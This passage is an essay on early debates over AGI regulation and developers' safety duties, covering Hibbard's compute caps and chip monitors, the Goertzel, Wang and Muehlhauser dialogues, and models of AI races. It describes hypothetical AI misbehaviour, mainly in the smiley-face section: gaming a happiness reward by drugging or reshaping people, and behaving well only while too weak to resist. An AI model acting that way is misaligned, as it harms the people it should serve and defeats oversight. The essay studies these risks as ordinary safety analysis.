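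He guessed 10^15, a million billion, for N. He wanted a number high enough to avoid restricting ordinary computing and low enough to exclude intelligence significantly greater than a human's. Most weather models would be exempt at any size because they don't learn. A harmless learning program that needed more computing power could get an individual exemption, and inspections would check how its owners used it. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

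Hibbard then offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, with contractors and several competing designs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design, and the project's huge resources would draw talented people away from illegal work. Under the looser one, the government would also license outside projects. Inspectors would work within their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the projects complied.

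To catch everyone else, Hibbard proposed monitoring the hardware. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Institute, had asked in an earlier mailing-list argument whether the government would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Hibbard's scheme didn't require that. Chips are made in only a few factories, and these would build a monitor into every chip more powerful than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10^15, the threshold was 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. The monitor would detect when somebody had joined enough of these chips together to work on one tightly connected problem, and would shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from a plan, which he opposed, to put copyright protection into every chip.

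A government could also ban open sales of chips faster than N/M operations per second and allow them only in certified, inspected computing centres. Anyone could still link fewer than M of the slower chips, because it would take at least M of them to reach N. Hibbard thought this was plenty of computing power for home users, who mostly wanted it for pictures and sound.

The police would look for people as well as machines, because an ambitious AI project needs many experts, who can take bribes, fall out and inform on each other. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would coordinate regulation and inspection. These measures would last only until the singularity, after which AIs would handle enforcement. He hoped those AIs would be safe.

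Hibbard listed three "wild cards" that could upset the plan. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10^30 operations per second. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit. Or Saddam Hussein might spend four lorry-loads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2s and some brilliant designers, and set them to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Hibbard didn't claim to have an answer to these. He wrote that no plan could meet every contingency, so the strategy would have to adapt.

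### Mannequins and smiley faces

On 29 May, Yudkowsky attacked the value, writing that an AI told to produce the signs of happiness could drug everyone or build "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. Such an AI would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight if it tried.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky's objection described a stupid machine, and that an intelligent one would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, food, freedom and meaningful work. He said that one of his own simple values was the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that he had "not for a second" thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording because of it. He added that the objection would apply to any value defined by things a machine could observe, and that refusing to define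 values that way left a loophole for people with bad motives.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's idea in a draft book chapter as an example of technical failure. This time the hypothetical AI filled the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that such an AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

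Yudkowsky answered that nobody hands the AI its own code and asks whether it looks right, because "the AI *is* the code". While the AI is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, it acts on its own judgement of what counts as a smile. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a small set of training examples that marks smiles as positive and frowns, cats and boats as negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit those examples perfectly. A superintelligence could see the difference between the two kinds of face and still have no reason to care about it.

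Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then manufacture things that agreed with it.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, a 2012 note, Hibbard accepted that his original idea was wrong because an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. This reason is close to Yudkowsky's remark about drugging people, if not to the mannequins. In each case the AI earns its reward by changing whatever the reward measures. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot because a newer paper of his had replaced the proposal.

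So a country that adopted Hibbard's rule in 2003 would have required every powerful learning machine to use a design that its author later rejected. Yudkowsky had described this danger in 2001. It is worse with a common standard than with a single project's policy, because a mistake in the standard binds every developer, including any that might otherwise have avoided it.

### The part that came back

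Without the sentence about happiness, the draft still has a limit on computing power, monitored chips, licences, inspectors inside the projects and an international inspectorate. None of these depends on a theory of what makes an AI safe. Lawmakers now use computing power to decide which developers a law covers, some leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and researchers have proposed monitoring AI chips. Most of the people behind these measures have probably never read Hibbard's email. They were looking for something an outsider could check, and it is easier to check a large computer than an AI's goal.

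Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second is now out of date. It was 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, and he had linked to a photograph of that machine to show what a serious AI project would look like. He also believed that chips would stop improving at around 10^12. A single high-end AI chip now performs about 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that AI work needs, so the rule would apply to an office with one machine containing such a chip. Any fixed limit will become outdated in this way unless somebody has the authority to change it.

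Yudkowsky had good reasons to take this part seriously. Restricting large computers would make it harder for anyone to brute-force an AI. In 2001 he had thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred, and licensing would keep the number down. His challenge had asked only for an improvement, and even a delay would be one. He could still have answered, as he had answered Bill Joy, that a limit would only cause a delay because hardware keeps getting cheaper.

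Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. He gave Hibbard's happiness rule as an example of the mistakes to expect. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard retorted that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

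Others on the list trusted the public even less. Samantha Atkins had written on 21 May that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Such views reminded Hibbard of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising ordinary people. His draft had ended with a section on the consent of the governed, which mattered more to him than the details. Whoever built the first superintelligence would be rich and powerful, so he wanted the builder to be a democratic government backed by an aggressive public movement.

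### How would the Institute enforce its own design?

By the end of 2005 Hibbard had concluded that the Institute's real plan was to build AI before anyone else. He didn't believe it could, because it was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Japanese government and the American defence department. Even if it came first, he expected the US government to take over the project. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or published it.

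The following May, shortly before the Singularity Summit at Stanford, Hibbard complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that none of the speakers seemed likely to advocate regulation. He suggested adding the sociologist James Hughes, who agreed that people discussing superintelligence had given regulation too little attention. Another list member advised Hibbard to submit questions to the organisers, and *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006) was one of them. Hibbard asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before any other organisation and have it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce the Institute's design except through government.

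The question leaves out persuasion, which was the Institute's official answer in 2001. But persuasion works only on people willing to listen, and Yudkowsky himself had said he saw little hope for the "casually agreeable", let alone people who were opposed. Without persuasion, the choice is much as Hibbard described it. The Institute has since leaned towards each option at different times. In 2013 Yudkowsky talked of a project that would "just go do it", and since 2023 the Institute has wanted governments to stop everyone.

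Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Institute by 2012, was more sympathetic to Hibbard. Their messages from April to July of that year, published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), began by listing points they agreed on, including that AGI was likely this century and posed existential risks. Hibbard was now doing technical research on AI safety himself, but he still thought the political problems were harder. He worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned its masters' values accurately and dominated everyone else on their behalf. He also told Muehlhauser that even if the Institute was right about the technical side, it would need politics to get everyone to build AI safely once somebody knew how.

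Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether anyone could slow AI down. Hibbard thought it impossible, since businesses, armies, politicians and medical researchers all wanted more capable systems, and he preferred to spend the effort on safety. Muehlhauser thought it very difficult but possible. He hoped to persuade a few key researchers to follow the example of Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He also considered getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared this might start an arms race.

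Muehlhauser pressed harder on the technical problem. He wrote that a superintelligence could certainly learn what people value, but that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard replied that any reasonable attempt to combine human values would rate extinction as about the worst possible outcome, so an AI built on those values would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that nobody could yet say precisely what counts as a human. Hibbard changed "maximally" bad to "nearly" maximally bad but otherwise kept his position. He admitted that he had no proof and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions.

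Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 that there was nothing to fight over. Nine years later, Muehlhauser, speaking for the same Institute, said he was "very worried" about AIs designed to serve only a narrow group. He was just as worried about well-meaning people who didn't take unintended consequences seriously enough. He wasn't sure whether the political problem or the technical one was harder.

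## Why did other AGI researchers reject the Institute's standard?

Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, the AGI researchers who argued with the Institute at greatest length, agreed that AGI could be disastrous and that its builders had to be careful. But they rejected the demand that nobody build an AGI until somebody had proved it safe. Goertzel thought such a proof was impossible, and Wang thought nobody could learn how to make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one.

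Goertzel had encountered an early form of the demand. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind about why the staff should stop what they were doing. As Goertzel remembers it, Yudkowsky believed then that only he knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence. Other AGI researchers are unlikely to accept a standard that permits only its author to build AGI.

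By October 2010, readers of Goertzel's blog were asking him for a proper reply. They emailed him for a couple of weeks, and eventually he wrote one.

### An argument nobody had written down

Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design for a "provably non-dangerous" one, is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for it. So he put one together from things that people around the Institute often said:

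1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly turn into one with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

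Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accepted its premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the second, because human values have changed throughout history and seemed to him fairly robust. But people made those changes gradually, with other people objecting. The premise is about a machine that has a slightly wrong copy of our values and the power to act on it, and history offers little evidence about that.

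He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on the fourth premise. He thought the odds would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

He also named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Scary Idea well but didn't accept it. Four years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known warnings about AGI, so a person could reject the Scary Idea in 2010 without being complacent.

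Goertzel still held this opinion in the spring of 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) records that Michael Anissimov of the Institute had promised him a rigorous write-up of the argument after the blog post, but neither Anissimov nor anyone else there had produced it. Goertzel didn't insist on mathematics and would have settled for something like the philosopher David Chalmers's careful paper on the plausibility of a Singularity. He suspected that anyone who tried to write up the argument would find "huge holes" in it.

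Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, answered, "I have the same complaint." He offered a new paper in which he and his colleague Anna Salamon claimed that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI could well follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value or benefit them enormously. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of the paper but pointed out that it contained no argument for the Scary Idea.

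The Institute's director was defending the claim that AGI *could* kill everyone, while some of its supporters were telling Goertzel that his AGI *would*. The director's weaker claim is enough to give every developer a duty of care, but it doesn't justify comparing a developer who lacks a proof of safety with the perpetrators of the Holocaust, as one of Goertzel's commenters did.

### Would a clever machine keep a stupid goal?

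Much of the disagreement was about what an intelligent machine would want. Goertzel gave the example of an AGI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought this was a stupid goal, and that a highly intelligent system able to revise its goals through experience would be very unlikely to end up with it. Muehlhauser couldn't see why the system would revise its goals, any more than the car-painting AI in the Institute's 2001 introduction would want to switch to red.

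Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel replied that what mattered was which combinations were likely in practice, not which were possible in principle. Bostrom had also argued that some intermediate aims, such as keeping one's present goals, help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. Goertzel didn't think this conclusion followed. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system makes plans, so it will find these aims useful and work around any rule that forbids them. Goertzel replied that Bostrom had claimed only that the aims help with "a wide range" of goals, not "nearly all" of them.

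Goertzel had found a real gap between what Bostrom argued and what the Scary Idea needs, but he then admitted to a gap in his own position. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog, raised properly, would turn out benevolent, but he could fully defend by argument only that it *might*. "In my case just like yours," he told Muehlhauser, "reason is far weaker than intuition." If neither side can support its confidence, developers on either side have a reason to find out more before the stakes rise.

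### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. A proof about the real world depends on assumptions, and somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. He asked whether the overwhelming majority of scientists would decide this or the Institute itself.

Another difficulty was that a proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists may revise. No one could state "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it, either. Even without these problems, Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee that a practical AGI would never stray far from its initial goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might allow such a guarantee, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would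 be unpredictable to some degree.

Wang reached the same conclusion from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he gave three reasons such a system could never be guaranteed safe. Its goals would change with its experience, which no designer could fully control. People would not agree on what its goals should be. And even with the right goals, it could do harm out of ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

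Muehlhauser hardly defended the idea of proof. He told Wang that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that it "looks impossible right now", though he added that hard problems often look impossible shortly before somebody has the key insight. He wanted people to work on Friendly AI because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

If Goertzel and Wang were right, no developer can prove an AGI safe before building it, so requiring every developer to do so amounts to a ban. Goertzel saw this, and wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither build AGI nor publish theories of how to build it.

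That doesn't make the ban wrong, though. If a proof is impossible, developers should adopt a more achievable standard when the danger is modest, as civil engineers do when they add a safety margin to a bridge, but perhaps they shouldn't build at all when the danger is enormous. A reader of Wang's dialogue pointed out that Wang had a good rebuttal to spending more on AI safety, but "no argument at all" against cutting research on AI capabilities. To get from "nobody can prove it safe" to "we may build it", Goertzel and Wang also needed their view that the danger was manageable, which they hadn't proved either.

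### Learning from baby AGIs

Goertzel thought theory alone was a poor way to work on the ethics of AGI. He proposed that researchers build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might create a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong.

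This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because at some point everybody has to stop and think, and Goertzel accepted that a pause might follow. He didn't explain what would make a developer in the lead wait for the rest of humanity to decide. The plan also depends on early systems staying weak enough to study, which he acknowledged that anyone who believed the Scary Idea would see as its great flaw. Even with a slow takeoff, an AI may behave well only while it is too weak to do anything else, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard.

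Wang also expected to learn about safety from "baby AGIs". He thought an AI's morality would depend mainly on its education, meaning control over its experience, especially early on. He argued that educating it well required understanding how it worked, so there was "no chance" of making an AGI safe before knowing how to build one. He accused the Institute of generalising from the wrong kind of system, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. His own system, NARS, had little in common with it.

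Muehlhauser answered that his definition covered both kinds, since either could use resources efficiently to achieve goals. He agreed that an AGI's intermediate goals would change with experience, but expected it to protect its final ones. If a superintelligence's only goal were to finish Super Mario Bros in thirty minutes, he could be fairly sure it would succeed, even if he couldn't predict any of its moves. He also had a list of safety problems, such as how to work out what people actually want, and researchers could start on most of them without knowing how to build an AGI.

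Much of the behaviour of today's language models comes from the text and feedback used to train them, which is closer to Wang's idea of educating a system than to the Institute's designs of 2001. But Wang expected that building such a system first would give developers enough understanding to teach it, and they have built very capable models that they only partly understand.

Wang's analogy with children also supports a common duty. He said that nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. That's true, but societies do require parents to feed their children, supervise them and keep them away from loaded guns. Wang also wrote that researchers "can and should always do our best" to make AGIs safer. Even if we accept his objection that developers can't be required to guarantee an AGI's safety, every developer still has a duty to teach its AGI competently.

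### Who has to justify themselves?

Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended that humanity speed up AI safety research and slow down AI capabilities research, so that safe superhuman AGI would come before any other kind. Their recommendation applied to everyone, and Wang told Muehlhauser it was wrong. He thought that restricting research because of "imaginary risks" did as much harm as risky research, and that safety would improve only through more research on all related topics.

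Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about bird flu. The virologist Ron Fouchier had recently altered the H5N1 virus, and Wang's rule seemed to imply that people should work hard on making it even deadlier. Wang didn't address the comparison. He replied that nobody yet had the evidence or the argument to ask other researchers to slow down for safety, although the Institute was welcome to promote its own line of research and attract people to it.

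That reply makes the question one of evidence. Biologists knew a good deal about what influenza does, whereas nobody in 2012 had an AGI to examine. But if a request to slow down has to wait for evidence, somebody has to look for it, and the people building the systems are best placed to do that.

In his second exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel also observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to *try* something, while *stopping* others takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. People do treat most projects, such as starting a restaurant, this way. But they expect developers of new drugs and nuclear reactors to show that these are acceptably safe, because a failure would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Goertzel accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, so it belongs in the same category as reactors.

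Goertzel replied that delay kills people too. Advanced AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life, so in his 2010 post he joked that holding it back over speculative worries amounted to "killing my grandma". About 55 million people were dying each year, out of about 7 billion. If AGI ended all death at once, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lose as many lives as a 0.8% chance of killing everybody. The delay would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Leaving future generations out of this calculation favours Goertzel, while leaving out other catastrophes that AGI might prevent favours the Institute. The result depends on how much safety a year of delay would buy, and neither side offered an estimate.

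### Nine suggestions for an open project

Goertzel set out his alternative in more detail with Joel Pitt, a colleague on OpenCog, an open-source project that the Institute had once helped to fund. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that developers could not guarantee that an AGI would be friendly, but could make it more likely.

| Suggestion | How it would work |
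|---|---|
| Give the AGI the capacity for ethical understanding | It combines explicit reasoning with habit, memories of similar situations and a sense of what others feel. |
| Teach it ethics in stages | Teachers set an example and explain their judgements. It learns to share before it studies justice. |
| Give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy | A few top goals govern much of its activity, though not necessarily all. |
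| Keep early self-improvement fairly slow | The AGI wants to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. |
| Connect it to the "Global Brain", the network of people, computers and the internet | Many people help to train it, and online consultation helps to set its goals. |
| Help people with opposed views to agree | Long, moderated discussions produce values that most people can accept. |
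| Create a community of AGIs | If one goes wrong, the others correct it. |
| Develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together | Researchers revise both after each advance. |
| Build advanced AGI sooner | Today's slower hardware and tools give ethics time to keep up. |

Some of these suit only certain designs, but any developer could keep self-improvement slow and under human supervision, or revise its theory before taking the next step, so a common standard could include both measures. However, Goertzel and Pitt thought it was impossible to estimate how much good the measures would do, and they conceded that a community of AGIs offers no protection if one member suddenly advances far beyond the rest.

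Goertzel and Pitt's last suggestion contradicts Muehlhauser and Salamon, but it closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that waiting makes things worse as computing power grows. Goertzel and Pitt still believed this in 2012, but by then the Institute wanted capability research to slow down.

Anyone can copy an open project and leave out the ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt recognised that terrorists might do this. They judged it the smaller danger, since terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public. They also distrusted elite groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. In an open project, outsiders could find flaws that a closed team would miss.

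They expected any government ban on AGI research to fail. They thought a ban would hit useful AI products if it came before a breakthrough convinced the public that human-level AGI was near, and that afterwards countries would be competing too hard to stop. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had also failed to agree on a rigorous test for progress towards AGI, so regulators would have no clear way to tell a clever call-centre program from an early AGI. This is a serious problem for any legal duty, because somebody has to know whom it binds. In 2003, Hibbard had already suggested avoiding it by drawing the line at computing power.

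### Did other developers need the Institute's theory?

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell considered the Institute from the perspective of someone deciding where donors should give, and published a long critique of it, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). After reading a draft, Muehlhauser commented that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered in clear writing. He had told Goertzel much the same.

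In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Crowley reposted Karnofsky's objection that the Institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it only displays the route and isn't trying to maximise anything. If other developers could build AGI in the same way, they could have most of its benefits without first working out which goals to give it, so they wouldn't need a theory of Friendliness.

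Yudkowsky (2012) answered this objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed such systems as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". As the label indicates, these tools produce plans, and someone who carries out a plan too complicated to check has let the machine decide. Developers have also gone beyond tools, first releasing language models that answered questions and then giving them the means to act, because customers wanted the work done for them. Karnofsky's distinction could support a rule that developers keep powerful systems as tools, but that rule would be another safety obligation, and developers would have to resist their customers to follow it.

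At least one AGI developer thought others needed the Institute. In an exchange with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling AI developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Tallinn wanted the Institute to produce practical safety tools, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AGI down if it behaves abnormally. He admitted that nobody knew how soon such tools would be needed, and Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue.

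Years later, Karnofsky gave another reason for his early doubts. Institute staff had seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well before anyone else. If they had been right, it would hardly have mattered whether other developers accepted their theory.

### Goertzel in 2026

Goertzel still wants to build AGI and still opposes stopping. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on the largest language models, he replied with *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (Goertzel, 2023). By 2026 he was arguing with both Anthropic, which wanted to preserve the option of a verified pause, and OpenAI, which preferred to keep going under American leadership.

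Goertzel argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that a verified pause works only if AGI needs huge data centres that inspectors can find. His current system, Hyperon, is meant to run on ordinary computers scattered around the world, which would leave inspectors with no such sites to monitor. But Goertzel, who admits he has a stake in the matter, is trying to create that situation himself. If Hyperon succeeds, he will have helped make a pause unenforceable, but if it fails, inspecting large data centres may still work.

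Some of his current views are closer to the Institute's than his reputation suggests. He told Shapira that even an AI less intelligent than people could kill everyone. He expects progress to accelerate once an AGI matches humans and can rewrite its own code, which would leave less time to study early systems. He has tried to convince himself that superintelligence will very probably become compassionate, but hasn't "quite managed to yet".

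Goertzel wants developers to make an AGI's reasoning visible, let others audit its changes to itself, and share control of it widely. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he welcomed signs that laws in Europe and elsewhere were moving towards auditable reasoning and institutional accountability. He concedes that these measures may not stop a small group from using a much weaker AGI to make a biological weapon.

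Goertzel, who refused to prove OpenCog safe, has also made explicit that everyone building AGI has to avoid a catastrophe, which he calls "clearing the floor". He wrote that the choice of architecture "never exempts anyone from clearing the floor". However, the rules he proposes for enforcing this duty would govern his own network, and companies outside it would not have to follow them.

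## What happens if only some developers carry the duty?

A safety obligation that binds only some developers, as Goertzel's rules would, does nothing about the dangers the others create. In a close race, it can make a disaster more likely by helping a less careful rival win. The case for a common standard is partly moral, based on what developers owe to other people, and partly strategic, based on what happens when careful developers compete with careless ones.

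### What developers owe to strangers

A 2018 recall covered over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that a failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Pedestrians haven't bought the car or agreed to the risk, but the manufacturer still owes them working brakes. The duty comes from the danger the cars create, so it doesn't depend on the company's name or what it does with its profits.

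The Singularity Institute volunteered for its duty, and a promise can add to a person's obligations, as when someone who joins a lifeboat crew has to go out in storms. But other sailors still have to keep a lookout, whether or not they joined a lifeboat crew. AGI developers are in the same position if their systems could seriously hurt people who have no dealings with the developers, and Goertzel and Wang accepted that possibility as readily as the Institute did.

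A good mission doesn't remove the duty either. An ambulance driver may go through a red light, but has to look for pedestrians first. A developer that never thought about the danger still has the duty, although Yudkowsky's 2001 standard would have excused it, just as a driver who never thinks about brakes is still responsible for them. The duty varies with the risk, so a student training a small model may owe strangers almost nothing, while a company training a far more capable one owes them a great deal.

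Everybody imposes some risk on strangers, if only by driving to work, so the duty can't be to create no risk. Askell and colleagues call development responsible if most people would tolerate the risk, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. They think the risk of irreversible catastrophe will generally have to be very low. People will disagree about the numbers, as Goertzel and the Institute did, but that disagreement is about how much care developers owe and doesn't exempt any of them from the duty.

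Whether one developer's care protects anybody depends on how its rivals respond to it.

### How a race uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

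A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's is greater than the runner-up's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a little less than s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, and since success is worth 1, that is also what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it does better by cutting its precautions and winning whenever

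s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of only D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it can afford 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can afford 0.6.

Nobody in this model wants a disaster. The leader would like to be completely safe, but then the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader would respond by cutting its own precautions a little, the runner-up would cut again, and so on until the runner-up had none left to cut. The model helps to explain why a developer's promises may depend on its lead. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead.

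Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Once everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams make close rivals more likely. In this example, the average capability gap between the top two teams is two-thirds when there are two teams and one-third when there are five. That fits Yudkowsky's guess that humanity might cope with ten leading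 projects but not a hundred.

However, adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Sharing information can also reduce the danger when enmity is low and skimping on safety gives a large advantage.

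The teams in this model choose their level of safety once, whereas real developers watch each other for years and adjust. It therefore doesn't follow that developers should generally hide their progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any time and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly breaks an understanding can build up a lead before its rival responds. This result seems more relevant to a standard that has to last for years.

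### Adding a rule to the race

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues has no regulator, though a commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested adding one. The figures below, which are not from their paper, extend the model by adding a regulator that requires some teams to choose safety of at least 0.5. There are two teams, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1.

| Who has to choose at least 0.5 | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
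|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Only the leader | Runner-up | About 0.2 | About 80% |
| Only the runner-up | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

When the rule binds both teams, the runner-up's safety level can't go below 0.5. The leader can then use its whole lead for further precautions, choose 0.8 and still win, so it does more than the rule requires. When the rule binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is worse than the winner's 0.3 without the rule. Binding only the runner-up works as well as binding both, because the leader was cutting precautions only to stay ahead of the runner-up.

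The rule therefore has to bind any team that could overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. A legislator can't know years in advance which teams those will be, which is a good reason to bind every plausible contender, but not every small developer. If a third team joins, exempt from the rule and 0.6 behind the leader, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.6 without risking its lead, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 40%. An exempt team that is 0.8 or more behind makes no difference.

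A strict rule for the leader alone can also reduce the risk. If the leader has to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the runner-up can win with a level of about 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to about 40%. With these numbers, a minimum for the leader alone is worse than no rule only if it is between 0.3 and 0.6. A minimum of 0.9 for both teams would reduce the risk much more, because the leader could then be completely safe.

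All this assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that every lab adds to the danger as it develops AI, and that a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A lab that goes faster improves its chance of winning the market, but it takes into account only a third of the extra danger it creates.

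Gan took a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In the race, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff reduces this share to 0.06%, which is practically a halt, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one lab slows down that much, the other two reduce their shares to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

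That is much better than the 80% in the two-team example, because a careful lab in Gan's model at least stops adding danger. Whether its rivals also slow down depends on how much they stand to win, and under some assumptions slight restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

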